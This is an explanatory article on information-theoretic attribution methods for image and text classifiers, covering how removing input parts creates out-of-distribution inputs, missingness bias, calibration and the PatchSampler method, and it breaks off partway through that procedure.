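# Information-theoretic attribution and the problem of undefined model behaviour on unseen inputs

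## What do attribution methods measure, and why do they remove parts of the input?

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to the output. Information-theoretic attribution methods base these scores on the mathematics of communication and express them in bits. Many of these methods, like many older ones, calculate the scores by removing part of the input and observing how the output changes. The altered inputs are often unlike anything in the model's training data, and researchers disagree about what can be learned from the model's output on them.

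Most models in this literature are classifiers, functions that take an input $x$, such as a photograph, and return a probability $p(y \mid x)$ for each class $y$ on a fixed list. The probabilities sum to 1, for example 0.8 for "gull", 0.1 for "kite" and 0.1 for "aeroplane". A deep neural network computes them through so many arithmetic operations that nobody can tell from the calculation why "gull" got 0.8. An attribution map summarises the calculation with one score per pixel, per patch (a small square of pixels) or, for text, per word. Laid over a photograph as colours, the scores show which regions drove the prediction.

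In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used an attribution map to examine an error by ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The classifier had predicted a cow in a photograph of several sheep. The map traced the prediction to the only black sheep, and they suspected that the training data held few black sheep. The map was informative even though the prediction was wrong, because an attribution describes the classifier rather than the scene.

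### The two steps

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, counted 26 published explanation methods that work by removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove parts, which output they measure and how they turn the results into a score. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers*, described the common procedure in two steps for the simple case of scoring one part at a time. Let $x_i$ be the part to score and $x_{\setminus i}$ everything else in the input.

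1. Estimate $p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$, the prediction without part $i$.
2. Compare it with the original prediction $p(y \mid x)$. The size of the difference is the attribution of part $i$.

Gradient-based attribution, the main alternative to removing parts of the input, uses the derivative of the output with respect to each input value to measure how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in that value.

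Comparing two predictions is easy, but getting the prediction without part $i$ is hard, because most models cannot accept an input with a part missing. An image classifier, for example, expects a grid of fixed size with a colour in every cell. Filling a cell with black or grey still gives the model a colour, and as Yi and colleagues point out, a grey pixel in an ordinary photograph means grey, not "no information". Every removal method therefore has to replace the part with something, so "removal" in this literature means any procedure that stands in for the absence of a part.

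### Three ways to fill the hole

In the photograph of the gull flying against a blue sky, the part to remove might be the patch containing its head.

Fixed-value removal paints the patch a constant colour. The classifier receives a gull with a grey square where its head was:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) \approx p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}, r),$$

where $r$ is the constant. For text, $r$ is often a special mask token.

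Marginal removal cuts the same patch out of many other photographs in the dataset and pastes each one in turn over the gull's head. One picture has a piece of lawn there, the next a car tyre or somebody's elbow. The classifier runs on each picture, and the method averages the results:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_i \sim p(X_i)}\left[\,p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}, \tilde{x}_i)\,\right].$$

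The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over replacement patches $\tilde{x}_i$ drawn without regard to the rest of the picture.

Conditional removal also averages, but only over patches that could plausibly sit in that spot, given the white body below and the sky around. The replacements are gulls' heads at other angles, heads of other seabirds, perhaps a head half hidden by a wing:

$$p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}_i \sim p(X_i \mid x_{\setminus i})}\left[\,p(y \mid x_{\setminus i}, \tilde{x}_i)\,\right].$$

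Other authors call these procedures baseline, interventional and observational removal.

Fixed-value removal needs only one run of the classifier per part, but the constant is arbitrary and the scores depend on it. A grey square over a gull's grey wing barely changes the image, so the wing receives almost no credit however much the classifier relies on it. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows the same arbitrariness in tabular data, using a model that makes a prediction from a person's height, weight and gender, with zero as the fixed value. A man's gender receives an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 if the data code men as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model.

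Marginal removal doesn't require choosing a constant, and it is easy to estimate because replacements can come from any sample of the data. But it ignores how the parts of an input depend on each other, so it can produce images like the gull with an elbow. Conditional removal respects those dependencies but is harder to estimate. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall. Hardly anyone else in the dataset has exactly that height, so there is hardly anything to average over. With photographs there is nothing to average over, since no two share all their remaining pixels. Practical versions therefore need an extra model, either a generative model that fills the removed part with plausible content or a surrogate model that learns to reproduce the classifier's output from incomplete inputs.

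The marginal and conditional averages agree when the removed part is statistically independent of the rest. Neighbouring patches of a photograph are far from independent, so the two averages generally give different scores for the same classifier and picture. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such choices in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Interpreting a score requires knowing how the method represents the removed part.

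Some operations that seem to remove part of an input don't fully remove it. Covert and colleagues require that a removed part's original value have no effect on the result. Blurring fails this requirement because a blurred patch still depends on its original content, and a large smooth object such as a mountain stays mostly intact.

The rest of this subject concerns the objection that removing part of an input can produce an out-of-distribution input. Machine-learning theory commonly assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a probability distribution $p(x)$, the training distribution. An input is out of distribution if $p(x)$ is zero or close to zero. Sarpong and Commey give an example in which two features always have equal values in the data, so $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ occur but mixed pairs do not. Setting one feature of $(1,1)$ to zero produces $(0,1)$, which is out of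 distribution. The gull with a grey square for a head and the gull with an elbow are also out of distribution. Conditional removal avoids this problem if the replacements really follow the right distribution. Yi and colleagues argue that when a classifier's output drops on an out-of-distribution picture, the cause may be the strangeness of the picture rather than the loss of the part.

### Measuring the change in bits

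The simplest way to compare the original prediction with the estimated prediction without part $i$ is to subtract one probability from the other, but this treats a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 the same as a fall from 0.11 to 0.01, even though the second nearly rules the class out. Information theory instead uses ratios of probabilities and their logarithms, which differ greatly between the two cases.

The unit, the bit, comes from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948). With logarithms to base 2, a device with two stable positions stores one bit, and $N$ such devices, which together have $2^N$ possible states, store $N$ bits. An outcome of probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin toss carries one. Natural logarithms give a different unit, but converting between the two only multiplies every score by a constant, so the ranking of the patches stays the same.

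Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y).$$

Entropy is the average information in an outcome, measured in bits. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same classes:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

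The divergence measures the average extra surprise of someone who expects $Q$ but observes data from $P$. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, illustrates it with an endless deck of playing cards. A player believes that the four suits are equally common, but someone has removed all the black cards. The divergence is one bit per card, and under the player's belief the probability of drawing only red cards in a hundred draws is about $10^{-30}$. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also not symmetric. If the player believes that the deck is all red but draws from a full one, the divergence is infinite, because the player gave black cards zero probability.

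Pointwise mutual information (PMI) concerns a single pair of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x; y) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

The score is the number of bits by which observing $x$ increases the support for $y$, and it is negative if $x$ decreases that support. Attribution compares the prediction with part $i$ to the prediction without it, so the score becomes $\log_2\left[\,p(y \mid x)\,/\,p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})\,\right]$.

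Mutual information is the average of PMI over all pairs of outcomes:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Mutual information, $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, is the average amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, where $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy of $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Mutual information is defined over a whole distribution of inputs, so scoring one patch of one photograph requires a more local measure, such as pointwise mutual information (PMI) or information gain. Information gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prediction without the patch to the prediction with it.

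Suppose that removing the gull's head changes the probabilities for gull, kite and aeroplane from (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) to (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The PMI of the head patch for "gull" is $\log_2(0.8/0.2)$, or 2 bits. For "kite" it is $\log_2(0.1/0.4)$, or −2 bits, which means the head is evidence against a kite. Information gain averages the PMI over all three classes, weighting each class by its probability in the original prediction, which gives $0.8 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.2$ bits. The difference in entropy between the two predictions is only 0.6 bits. It misses part of the change because entropy depends only on how spread out a prediction is, not on which class is most likely.

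PMI can rise sharply for a class that remains very unlikely, because it is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. A class whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.0001 gains 3.3 bits, more than the gull gained from its head. Interpreting PMI therefore requires looking at the probabilities as well.

### Shapley values and the deletion test

Scoring parts one at a time gives misleading scores when the parts interact. If a classifier outputs "gull" only when both the beak and the webbed feet are visible, removing either one destroys the prediction. Each part therefore gets full credit, and the scores add up to twice the effect of removing both. If either the beak or the feet would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero.

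The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, deals with both cases by adding parts in every possible order. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when only the parts in the set $S$ are present. For an input of $d$ parts,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\,v(S_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi})\,\right],$$

where the sum runs over all orders $\pi$ and $S_i^{\pi}$ is the set of parts that come before $i$ in that order. The Shapley value is a part's average contribution at the moment it joins. Chen and colleagues compare it to dividing a company's profit among its employees according to how much the profit rises when each one joins the others at work. The beak and the feet receive half the credit each, whether the classifier needs both or either.

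Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ sets of parts. Even a photograph cut into a coarse five-by-five grid has more than 33 million such sets. Somebody must also still decide what the classifier receives in place of the absent parts. Many of the sets leave out most of the picture, so this choice matters even more than when a single patch is missing.

Researchers who want to compare attribution maps often use the deletion test, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed together with their own method. The test deletes pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class as the picture disappears. Plotted against the fraction of pixels deleted, the probability traces a curve, and the result is the area under it:

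$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 p(y \mid x^{(t)})\,dt,$$

where $x^{(t)}$ is the picture with a fraction $t$ of its pixels gone. If the map has found the pixels that matter, the probability collapses early and the area is small, so lower is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets an area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must go before the classifier loses the bird entirely. That reading is exact only for a curve that stays at 1 and then drops straight to 0; a gentler slope can enclose the same area.

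Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by setting them to a constant value. They decided against blurring because a good classifier can often recover a small blurred region from its surroundings. Their test therefore scores attribution maps by the classifier's output on images with increasingly large blank areas, and these images are unlike the photographs in the training data.

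## Why is a model's behaviour on unseen inputs called ill-defined?

Yi and colleagues have made two different claims against filling an image patch with grey, black or blur, and the two need different evidence. In the first version of their paper, from September 2020, they write that the fill takes the image out of the training distribution and results in "ill-defined behavior". In the 2021 version, they argue instead that the classifier's predicted probability "rapidly drops" on such images.

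"Ill-defined" can't mean that the classifier gives no answer. A trained network is a fixed function. Given the gull with a grey square for a head, it returns a definite list of probabilities, and it returns the same list every time. The phrase makes more sense as a statement about training, which searches for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average penalty on $N$ labelled examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

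Here $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the prediction for example $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct class, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the penalty for the mismatch between them. The grey-headed gull is not among the examples, so it adds no term to the sum. A classifier could give it 0.9 for "gull" or 0.9 for "aeroplane" and score equally well in training. Its output for the gull is a side effect of fitting the parameters to other pictures.

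The same is true of any new photograph, but new photographs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Classifiers handle most of them well, and developers routinely check this by measuring accuracy on a held-out sample. That sample ordinarily contains no gulls with greyed-out heads, so the measured accuracy doesn't cover them.

The claim that probabilities drop is more specific than the claim that training leaves the output unconstrained. It could be false even if the output is unconstrained, since the probability could also rise. The two claims also imply different errors. If strange fill always lowers the probability of the predicted class, every patch gets too high a score. This would be fairly harmless if the excess were the same for every patch, because the ranking wouldn't change. If the effect varies from patch to patch, or sometimes raises the probability, the ranking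 goes wrong as well.

### The ptarmigan

Yi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a bird, for which the image classifier VGG19 gives "ptarmigan" a probability of 0.44. They replaced parts of the picture using an earlier method, prediction difference analysis, which draws the new pixels from a Gaussian distribution. Replacing the bird at the centre lowered the probability to 0.19, but replacing a piece of the background lowered it further, to 0.16.

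The PMI is $\log_2(0.44/0.19)$, or 1.2 bits, for the bird and $\log_2(0.44/0.16)$, or 1.5 bits, for the background. Anyone reading the attribution map would conclude that the classifier recognises ptarmigans by their surroundings. Yi and colleagues blame the unrealistic fill, which they think gave an uninformative patch a high score.

Prediction difference analysis attempted conditional removal by averaging over replacements, but averaging does not protect against unseen kinds of input if the replacements come from a poor model of photographs.

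The two numbers alone don't rule out that the classifier really relies on the background, as it might if most ptarmigans in its training data stood in similar terrain. The better evidence is that the prediction barely changed when Yi and colleagues filled the background with more realistic patches. That makes their diagnosis plausible for this photograph, though it is a single picture that they chose as an illustration.

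### The random seed and the model's prior

The usual objection is that nobody can tell whether a prediction changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trace this argument to Hooker and colleagues and find it too weak. They reply that for a single trained model the cause is clear, since replacing part of the input changed the prediction. Training on such inputs might have led to a different prediction, but it would also have produced a different model.

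This seems right about causation. VGG19 does give 0.16 when Gaussian samples replace that piece of background, and the score of 1.5 bits correctly measures the change. The problem with the score must lie elsewhere, and Hase and colleagues locate it in what people take an attribution to mean.

Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they borrow from Jacovi and Goldberg for explanations that communicate a different kind of information from the kind people expect. They suggest that people expect attributions to show how the model has learned to treat parts of the input as evidence for or against a decision. For an unseen input, the model had nothing to learn from, so other factors largely determine its output. One is the random seed, the number that fixes the network's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Another is the model's prior,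 roughly the predictions that its design and settings favour before the data have any influence.

Their example is a classifier built on BERT, a language model, and trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a fixed-value method replaces the word with the mask token, which is then the whole input. Every word's score therefore compares $f(\text{word})$ with the same number, $f(\text{mask})$, which the classifier could not have learned from the dictionary because the mask token is not in it.

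Suppose two classifiers, trained identically except for the seed, give the same probabilities for every word in the dictionary, including 0.6 for "positive" on the word "decent". For the mask token, the first gives "positive" a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.7. The PMI of "decent" for the positive class is then $\log_2(0.6/0.5)$, or 0.26 bits, in the first and $\log_2(0.6/0.7)$, or −0.22 bits, in the second. The word counts as evidence for a positive label in the first classifier and against it in the second, even though their outputs on real words are identical.

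BERT's developers used the mask token in an earlier stage of training, when the network learned to guess hidden words. That stage gave the token some meaning but no sentiment. Hase and colleagues count an input as out of distribution if it is unlike the data used in the final stage, when the model learns its task.

Seeds and settings also affect predictions on familiar inputs, as Hase and colleagues acknowledge, but they matter less there because the data pull different training runs towards similar answers. Their claim about what people expect is also a suggestion, and they allow that different groups may read attributions differently. The argument holds for most readers of an attribution map, who want to know about the bird and its background, and it doesn't depend on whether probabilities rise or fall. But an engineer who wants to know how a camera system will respond to mud on the lens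 has good reason to care about its output on strange pictures, whatever produced that output. Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on incomplete inputs.

### Does confidence fall on unseen inputs?

Yi and colleagues support the claim that probabilities drop by citing earlier research on detecting unfamiliar inputs, including *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel found that a classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its top class, tends to be lower on out-of-distribution inputs. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and then gave it pictures of scenes from another collection. When a CIFAR-10 picture and a scene are picked at random, the network's confidence is higher on the CIFAR-10 picture about 95% of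 the time.

The research suggests that confidence tends to drop on strange inputs, but a network can still be confidently wrong. The same network's average confidence on the scenes was 72%, where an even split over ten classes would give 10%. A classifier of handwritten digits averaged 91% confidence on pure Gaussian noise and 92% on typeface characters from another dataset. The strange inputs in these experiments were strange all over, unlike a photograph with one odd patch.

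Networks can even become more confident as inputs get stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a large family of networks that use the ReLU, a simple operation that passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the space of all possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within a region, the raw class scores, called logits, are a linear function of the input plus a constant:

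$$z(x) = Vx + a, \qquad p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}.$$

As an input $x$ is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one region and stays there, because the number of regions is finite. In that region the logits are $\alpha Vx + a$, so the gaps between them grow linearly with $\alpha$. The probabilities depend on the exponentials of those gaps. A gap of $0.1\alpha$ between the top two classes makes the first about 2.7 times as probable as the second at $\alpha = 10$ and about 22,000 times at $\alpha = 100$. In the limit, the top class has probability 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical rows in $V$, and it works for almost every direction away from the data.

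The theorem doesn't directly cover photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be multiplied without limit. A grey square is well inside that range. The theorem shows that confidence doesn't always fall with distance from the data, but it can't be used to predict how a particular fill will affect a model's output.

The best evidence for a regular decline comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They question the common belief that networks behave erratically on unseen inputs, and propose that a classifier's predictions drift towards the class frequencies in the training data, which are the best guess one can make without seeing the input. They measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small model to tell it apart from the training set, then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's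 predictions and this constant guess. Across eight image and text datasets, with shifts such as added noise and photographs replaced by sketches, the predictions moved closer to the constant guess as the inputs became less familiar.

Kang and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming signal by weights and adds constants called biases. Signals from familiar inputs lie mostly along directions that the weights pass on strongly. Signals from unfamiliar inputs fit those directions less well, so they shrink from layer to layer until the biases determine most of the output. The researchers computed the output from the biases alone and found that it was close to the constant guess. This is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues, which concerns inputs so large that the biases have little effect.

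If strange fill has this effect, it would explain the ptarmigan result. VGG19 was trained on ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes of roughly equal size, so the constant guess is about 0.001 for each class. Odd pixels anywhere in the picture would move the output from 0.44 towards 0.001, whether or not the original pixels mattered. The output would then be fairly predictable, but we would learn little about the patch from it.

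Kang and colleagues describe a tendency and do not claim to know exactly when it holds. They report exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has deliberately altered to mislead the network. The tendency can also fail on pictures with missing patches.

### What image classifiers do with missing patches

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded how ResNet-50's predictions changed. With half of each picture blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". If the network had shifted towards predicting each class according to its frequency, its predictions would have stayed spread over the classes. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

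"Crossword puzzle" makes some sense as a label for a picture of a flatworm covered in a grid of black squares. The classifier seems to treat the squares as content, and its training data include crosswords but not half-blackened flatworms. Some of the trouble with fixed-value removal may therefore come from the fill looking too much like a class the model has learned.

The order of removal made little difference. ResNet-50 changed its predictions quickly even when the researchers removed the least conspicuous squares first. Once a quarter of the picture was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. Filling the squares with the dataset's average colour or with random colours gave similar results. Blurring, which preserves some of the content, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

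These distortions carry over into attributions. Jain and colleagues computed explanations using eight fill colours with LIME, which blanks out random regions of an image and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For ResNet-50, the top regions found with two different colours agreed hardly more than those of two random explanations would. The same confound affects tests that evaluate attributions by deleting pixels.

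A different type of network, the vision transformer, did much better. It cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a token (a list of numbers that also records the patch's position) and processes the tokens as a set. The set can have any size, so one can remove patches by leaving out their tokens without replacing them. With patches removed this way, a small vision transformer, ViT-S, mostly kept its original prediction or moved to a related class, even when large parts of the picture were gone. Blacking out pixels harmed ViT-S more than dropping tokens did, but much less than it harmed ResNet-50. How ill-defined the behaviour is therefore depends on the network as well as the input.

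Keeping the right class is a fairly weak requirement. Information-theoretic scores use the probabilities themselves, so those have to be right too. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) measures how well calibrated they are. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual class frequencies, so that about 70% of the cases given a probability of 0.7 belong to the class. The paper's calibration error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the actual class frequencies to the stated probabilities. A two-class model that always gave its predicted class a probability of 90% but was right 60% of the time would have an error of 0.31 in natural-log units.

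Decker and colleagues removed varying fractions of the pixels in ImageNet photographs by setting them to zero or blurring them. The table shows each classifier's calibration error at the fraction where that error was highest. DenseNet121 is the same general type of network as ResNet50, and SigLIP is an image-and-text model that classifies pictures without specific training on the ImageNet classes.

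| Classifier | Zero fill | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.416 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.071 |
| ViT | 0.262 | 0.037 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.055 |

The newer architectures do better, but their errors remain large with zero fill. For most classifiers, the error grew as more of the picture was removed. ResNet50's error was largest when only a little was missing, which is a problem for methods that remove a single patch at a time. Temperature scaling, the standard calibration technique, divides all logits by one constant chosen on intact pictures. It doesn't reliably reduce the error, and for the vision transformer it raised the worst error from 0.262 to 0.306.

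Decker and colleagues also proved how such errors enter an information-theoretic score. Let $f_S$ be the classifier's prediction when only the parts in the set $S$ remain intact, and $f_\varnothing$ its prediction when none do. Define the predictive power $v(S)$ as the average reduction in the standard logarithmic penalty from having the parts in $S$. Then

$$v(S) = D(P_Y \,\|\, f_\varnothing) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

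The middle term is the mutual information between the restricted prediction and the true class, which is the quantity of interest. The first term is a bias that appears when the prediction for a completely blanked input differs from the overall class frequencies $P_Y$. The last term is the calibration error. The first and last terms are zero if the classifier is calibrated on every altered input the method uses. The equation applies to averages over a dataset. For a single image, Decker and colleagues could prove only a loose bound on the error.

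### Tumours that disappear

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer to find tumours in brain scans, where the direction of an error matters a great deal. The model correctly predicted "tumor" for one scan, but predicted "healthy" after the researchers blacked out patches unrelated to the tumour, which was still clearly visible. Masking also shifted predictions towards "healthy" across the dataset.

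Part of such a shift could be legitimate, since a scan shows no sign of illness when a black square covers the tumour. But the shift persisted when the researchers did not cover the central patches, where the tumours were most likely to be.

They measure the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies of the predicted classes with and without masking. If a model calls half the intact scans healthy and 90% of the masked ones, the bias is

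$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

The measure detects only overall shifts. If masking flipped the predictions for equal numbers of scans in each direction, the bias would be zero even though many predictions, and the attributions based on them, had changed.

Sridhar and colleagues ran similar experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that answered medical exam questions with some words replaced by a placeholder string, and on XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data. XGBoost has a built-in way of handling missing values, but using it made the bias worse on two of the three medical tables, so a model that accepts missing values doesn't necessarily handle them sensibly.

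They left the models unchanged and fitted a correction to the logits, $Wz + b$, so that the corrected prediction on a masked input would match the original prediction on the intact one. Their most interesting result is that this small correction reduced the bias in images, text and tables, often by more than retraining the whole model did. Decker and colleagues had similar success with an even simpler correction, a separate temperature for each range of missing fractions. It cut the vision transformer's worst error under zero fill from 0.262 to 0.008 without changing the top-ranked class.

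The outputs on masked inputs evidently still carry much information about the class, since no such correction could work if they were arbitrary. The information is distorted, but the distortion is regular enough to estimate from examples, so "ill-defined" is too strong a word. However, attributions made with the correction describe the corrected model rather than the original one.

### Text and the missing word

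Removing part of the input might seem easier with language models, because a word can be deleted from a sentence. Hase and colleagues tested deleting words and four other ways of removing them from the inputs of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model. They trained ten copies of each model, with different seeds, on each of two tasks. One task was judging the sentiment of film reviews, and the other was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured the loss of accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so the differences between methods must come from what the model received in their place.

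The mask token worked well, and so did blocking the model's attention to the removed words, which keeps their positions but hides their content. Deleting the words lowered RoBERTa's score on film reviews by up to 4.7 percentage points more than blocking attention did. Replacing the words' internal representations with zeros lowered BERT's score on the same task by up to 10.5 points more than the mask token did. BERT's earlier training with the mask token may explain part of the token's advantage.

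The fifth method averaged over plausible words supplied by a language model, as conditional removal requires. It was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how far an input is out of distribution, but the proxy is doubtful here because the new words can change the meaning of the text. When most of a review is replaced, they can easily turn a complaint into praise, and a classifier that follows them will lose accuracy on text that looks normal.

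Most current language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from those before it, and they lack even BERT's mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that such models have no trained representation of absence. Zeros and padding tokens, the filler that brings texts to equal length, are out-of-distribution for them. The paper instead uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask came to mean "no information here".

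Other recent work on autoregressive and image-and-text models still uses substitutes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that reason about pictures, tests its attributions by replacing words in the question with padding tokens. *DeltaTrace* (2026) replaces parts of a prompt with the end-of-sequence token and scores them by how much this lowers the probability of a fixed response. In training, that token marks the end of a text, so a run of them in the middle of a question is probably rare or absent in the training data.

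## How do Yi and colleagues measure the information in a patch?

Yi and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and try to give it pictures that look more ordinary. They remove one small square of a photograph at a time, fill the hole with several plausible replacements in turn, average the classifier's predictions and express the change from the original prediction in bits. The method grew out of two earlier ones, one that moved a grey square across the picture and another that drew the missing pixels from a Gaussian distribution.

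### From a grey square to Gaussian samples

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier recognises the object in a picture or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a region is the fall in that probability when the square covers it. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball".

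That answer is easy to interpret because the picture does contain a tennis ball. Fixed-value removal doesn't reliably produce sensible answers, as the "crossword puzzle" predictions for half-blackened photographs show.

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, replaced the grey square with samples. Their method, prediction difference analysis, extends one that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko published in 2008. The older method removed one input value at a time and averaged the predictions over that value's distribution in the data, which is called marginal removal. Zintgraf and colleagues removed whole patches and made the replacements depend on nearby pixels. They argued that a model of small patches is enough because a pixel depends most strongly on its close neighbours, and does so in the same way everywhere in a picture.

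For photographs they usually removed a 10-by-10 patch and looked at the 14-by-14 square around it, which leaves a visible frame two pixels wide. They modelled the pixels with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describing how the pixels vary together. Call the missing pixels $a$ and the frame $b$. By a standard result, the missing pixels given the frame also follow a Gaussian, with

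$$\mu_{a \mid b} = \mu_a + \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(b - \mu_b), \qquad \Sigma_{a \mid b} = \Sigma_{aa} - \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{ba}.$$

The colours of the frame appear in the first formula but not in the second. The Gaussian therefore adjusts the average colour of the fill to its surroundings, but adds the same amount of variation to every hole, whether in clear sky or in foliage. This variation makes a filled square look conspicuously grainy against a smooth background, which may help to explain why the method scored the background of the ptarmigan photograph higher than the bird.

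Zintgraf and colleagues averaged the predictions over ten samples and compared the result with the original prediction using the weight of evidence,

$$\mathrm{WE}_i(y \mid x) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{1 - p(y \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})}.$$

Each fraction is the odds of the class, meaning the probability that the class is correct divided by the probability that it isn't. Positive values count as evidence for the class and negative values as evidence against it.

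Zintgraf and colleagues also compared their Gaussian samples with marginal removal, which replaced each patch with patches from the same location in other photographs. Marginal removal gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, for example in a picture of a saxophone. The Gaussian samples concentrated the scores around the object. But the method was slow, taking 20 minutes per picture for AlexNet, a fairly small network, and 70 minutes for the 16-layer VGG network. They expected a better generative model to improve the results but slow the calculation further.

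### PatchSampler

Yi and colleagues built a better generative model, PatchSampler, which predicts an 8-by-8 patch from the 24-by-24 square around it. PatchSampler is a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. They trained it on the same ImageNet photographs as the classifier.

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, which are the intensities of red, green and blue. For each colour of each missing pixel, PatchSampler outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values, so an 8-by-8 patch has 192 distributions. In a clear sky they can be narrow, so that every sample is nearly the same blue. At the edge between a white bird and the sky they can have two peaks, one for white and one for blue. A Gaussian, which has only one peak, would make the colours between white and blue the most likely.

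PatchSampler also uses more context. It predicts 64 missing pixels from the 512 around them, whereas prediction difference analysis predicted 100 from 96.

Giving every pixel its own distribution can produce unrealistic patches. Suppose the surroundings leave open whether a hole contains white feathers or blue sky. If the sampler draws each value separately, some pixels come out white and their neighbours blue, so the patch looks speckled and is less realistic than an all-white or all-blue one. The surroundings usually leave less doubt than this, but patches that are hard to predict are also the ones that can get high scores.

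Yi and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception distance to compare how realistic the filled pictures were. It compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from two collections of images, and a lower value means the collections are more alike. PatchSampler's pictures scored much lower than those with Gaussian fill, though the paper gives the values only in a chart. Because the distance describes whole collections, it can't establish that a particular replacement is probable where it appears.

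### From eight predictions to two maps

The full procedure for one photograph $x$ is as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the intact photograph to get $p(y \mid x)$ for every class.
2. Select an 8-by-8 patch $x_r$ and the 24-by-24 square centred on it.
3. Draw $N = 8$ replacements $\tilde{x}_r^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{x}_r^{(8)}$ from PatchSampler.
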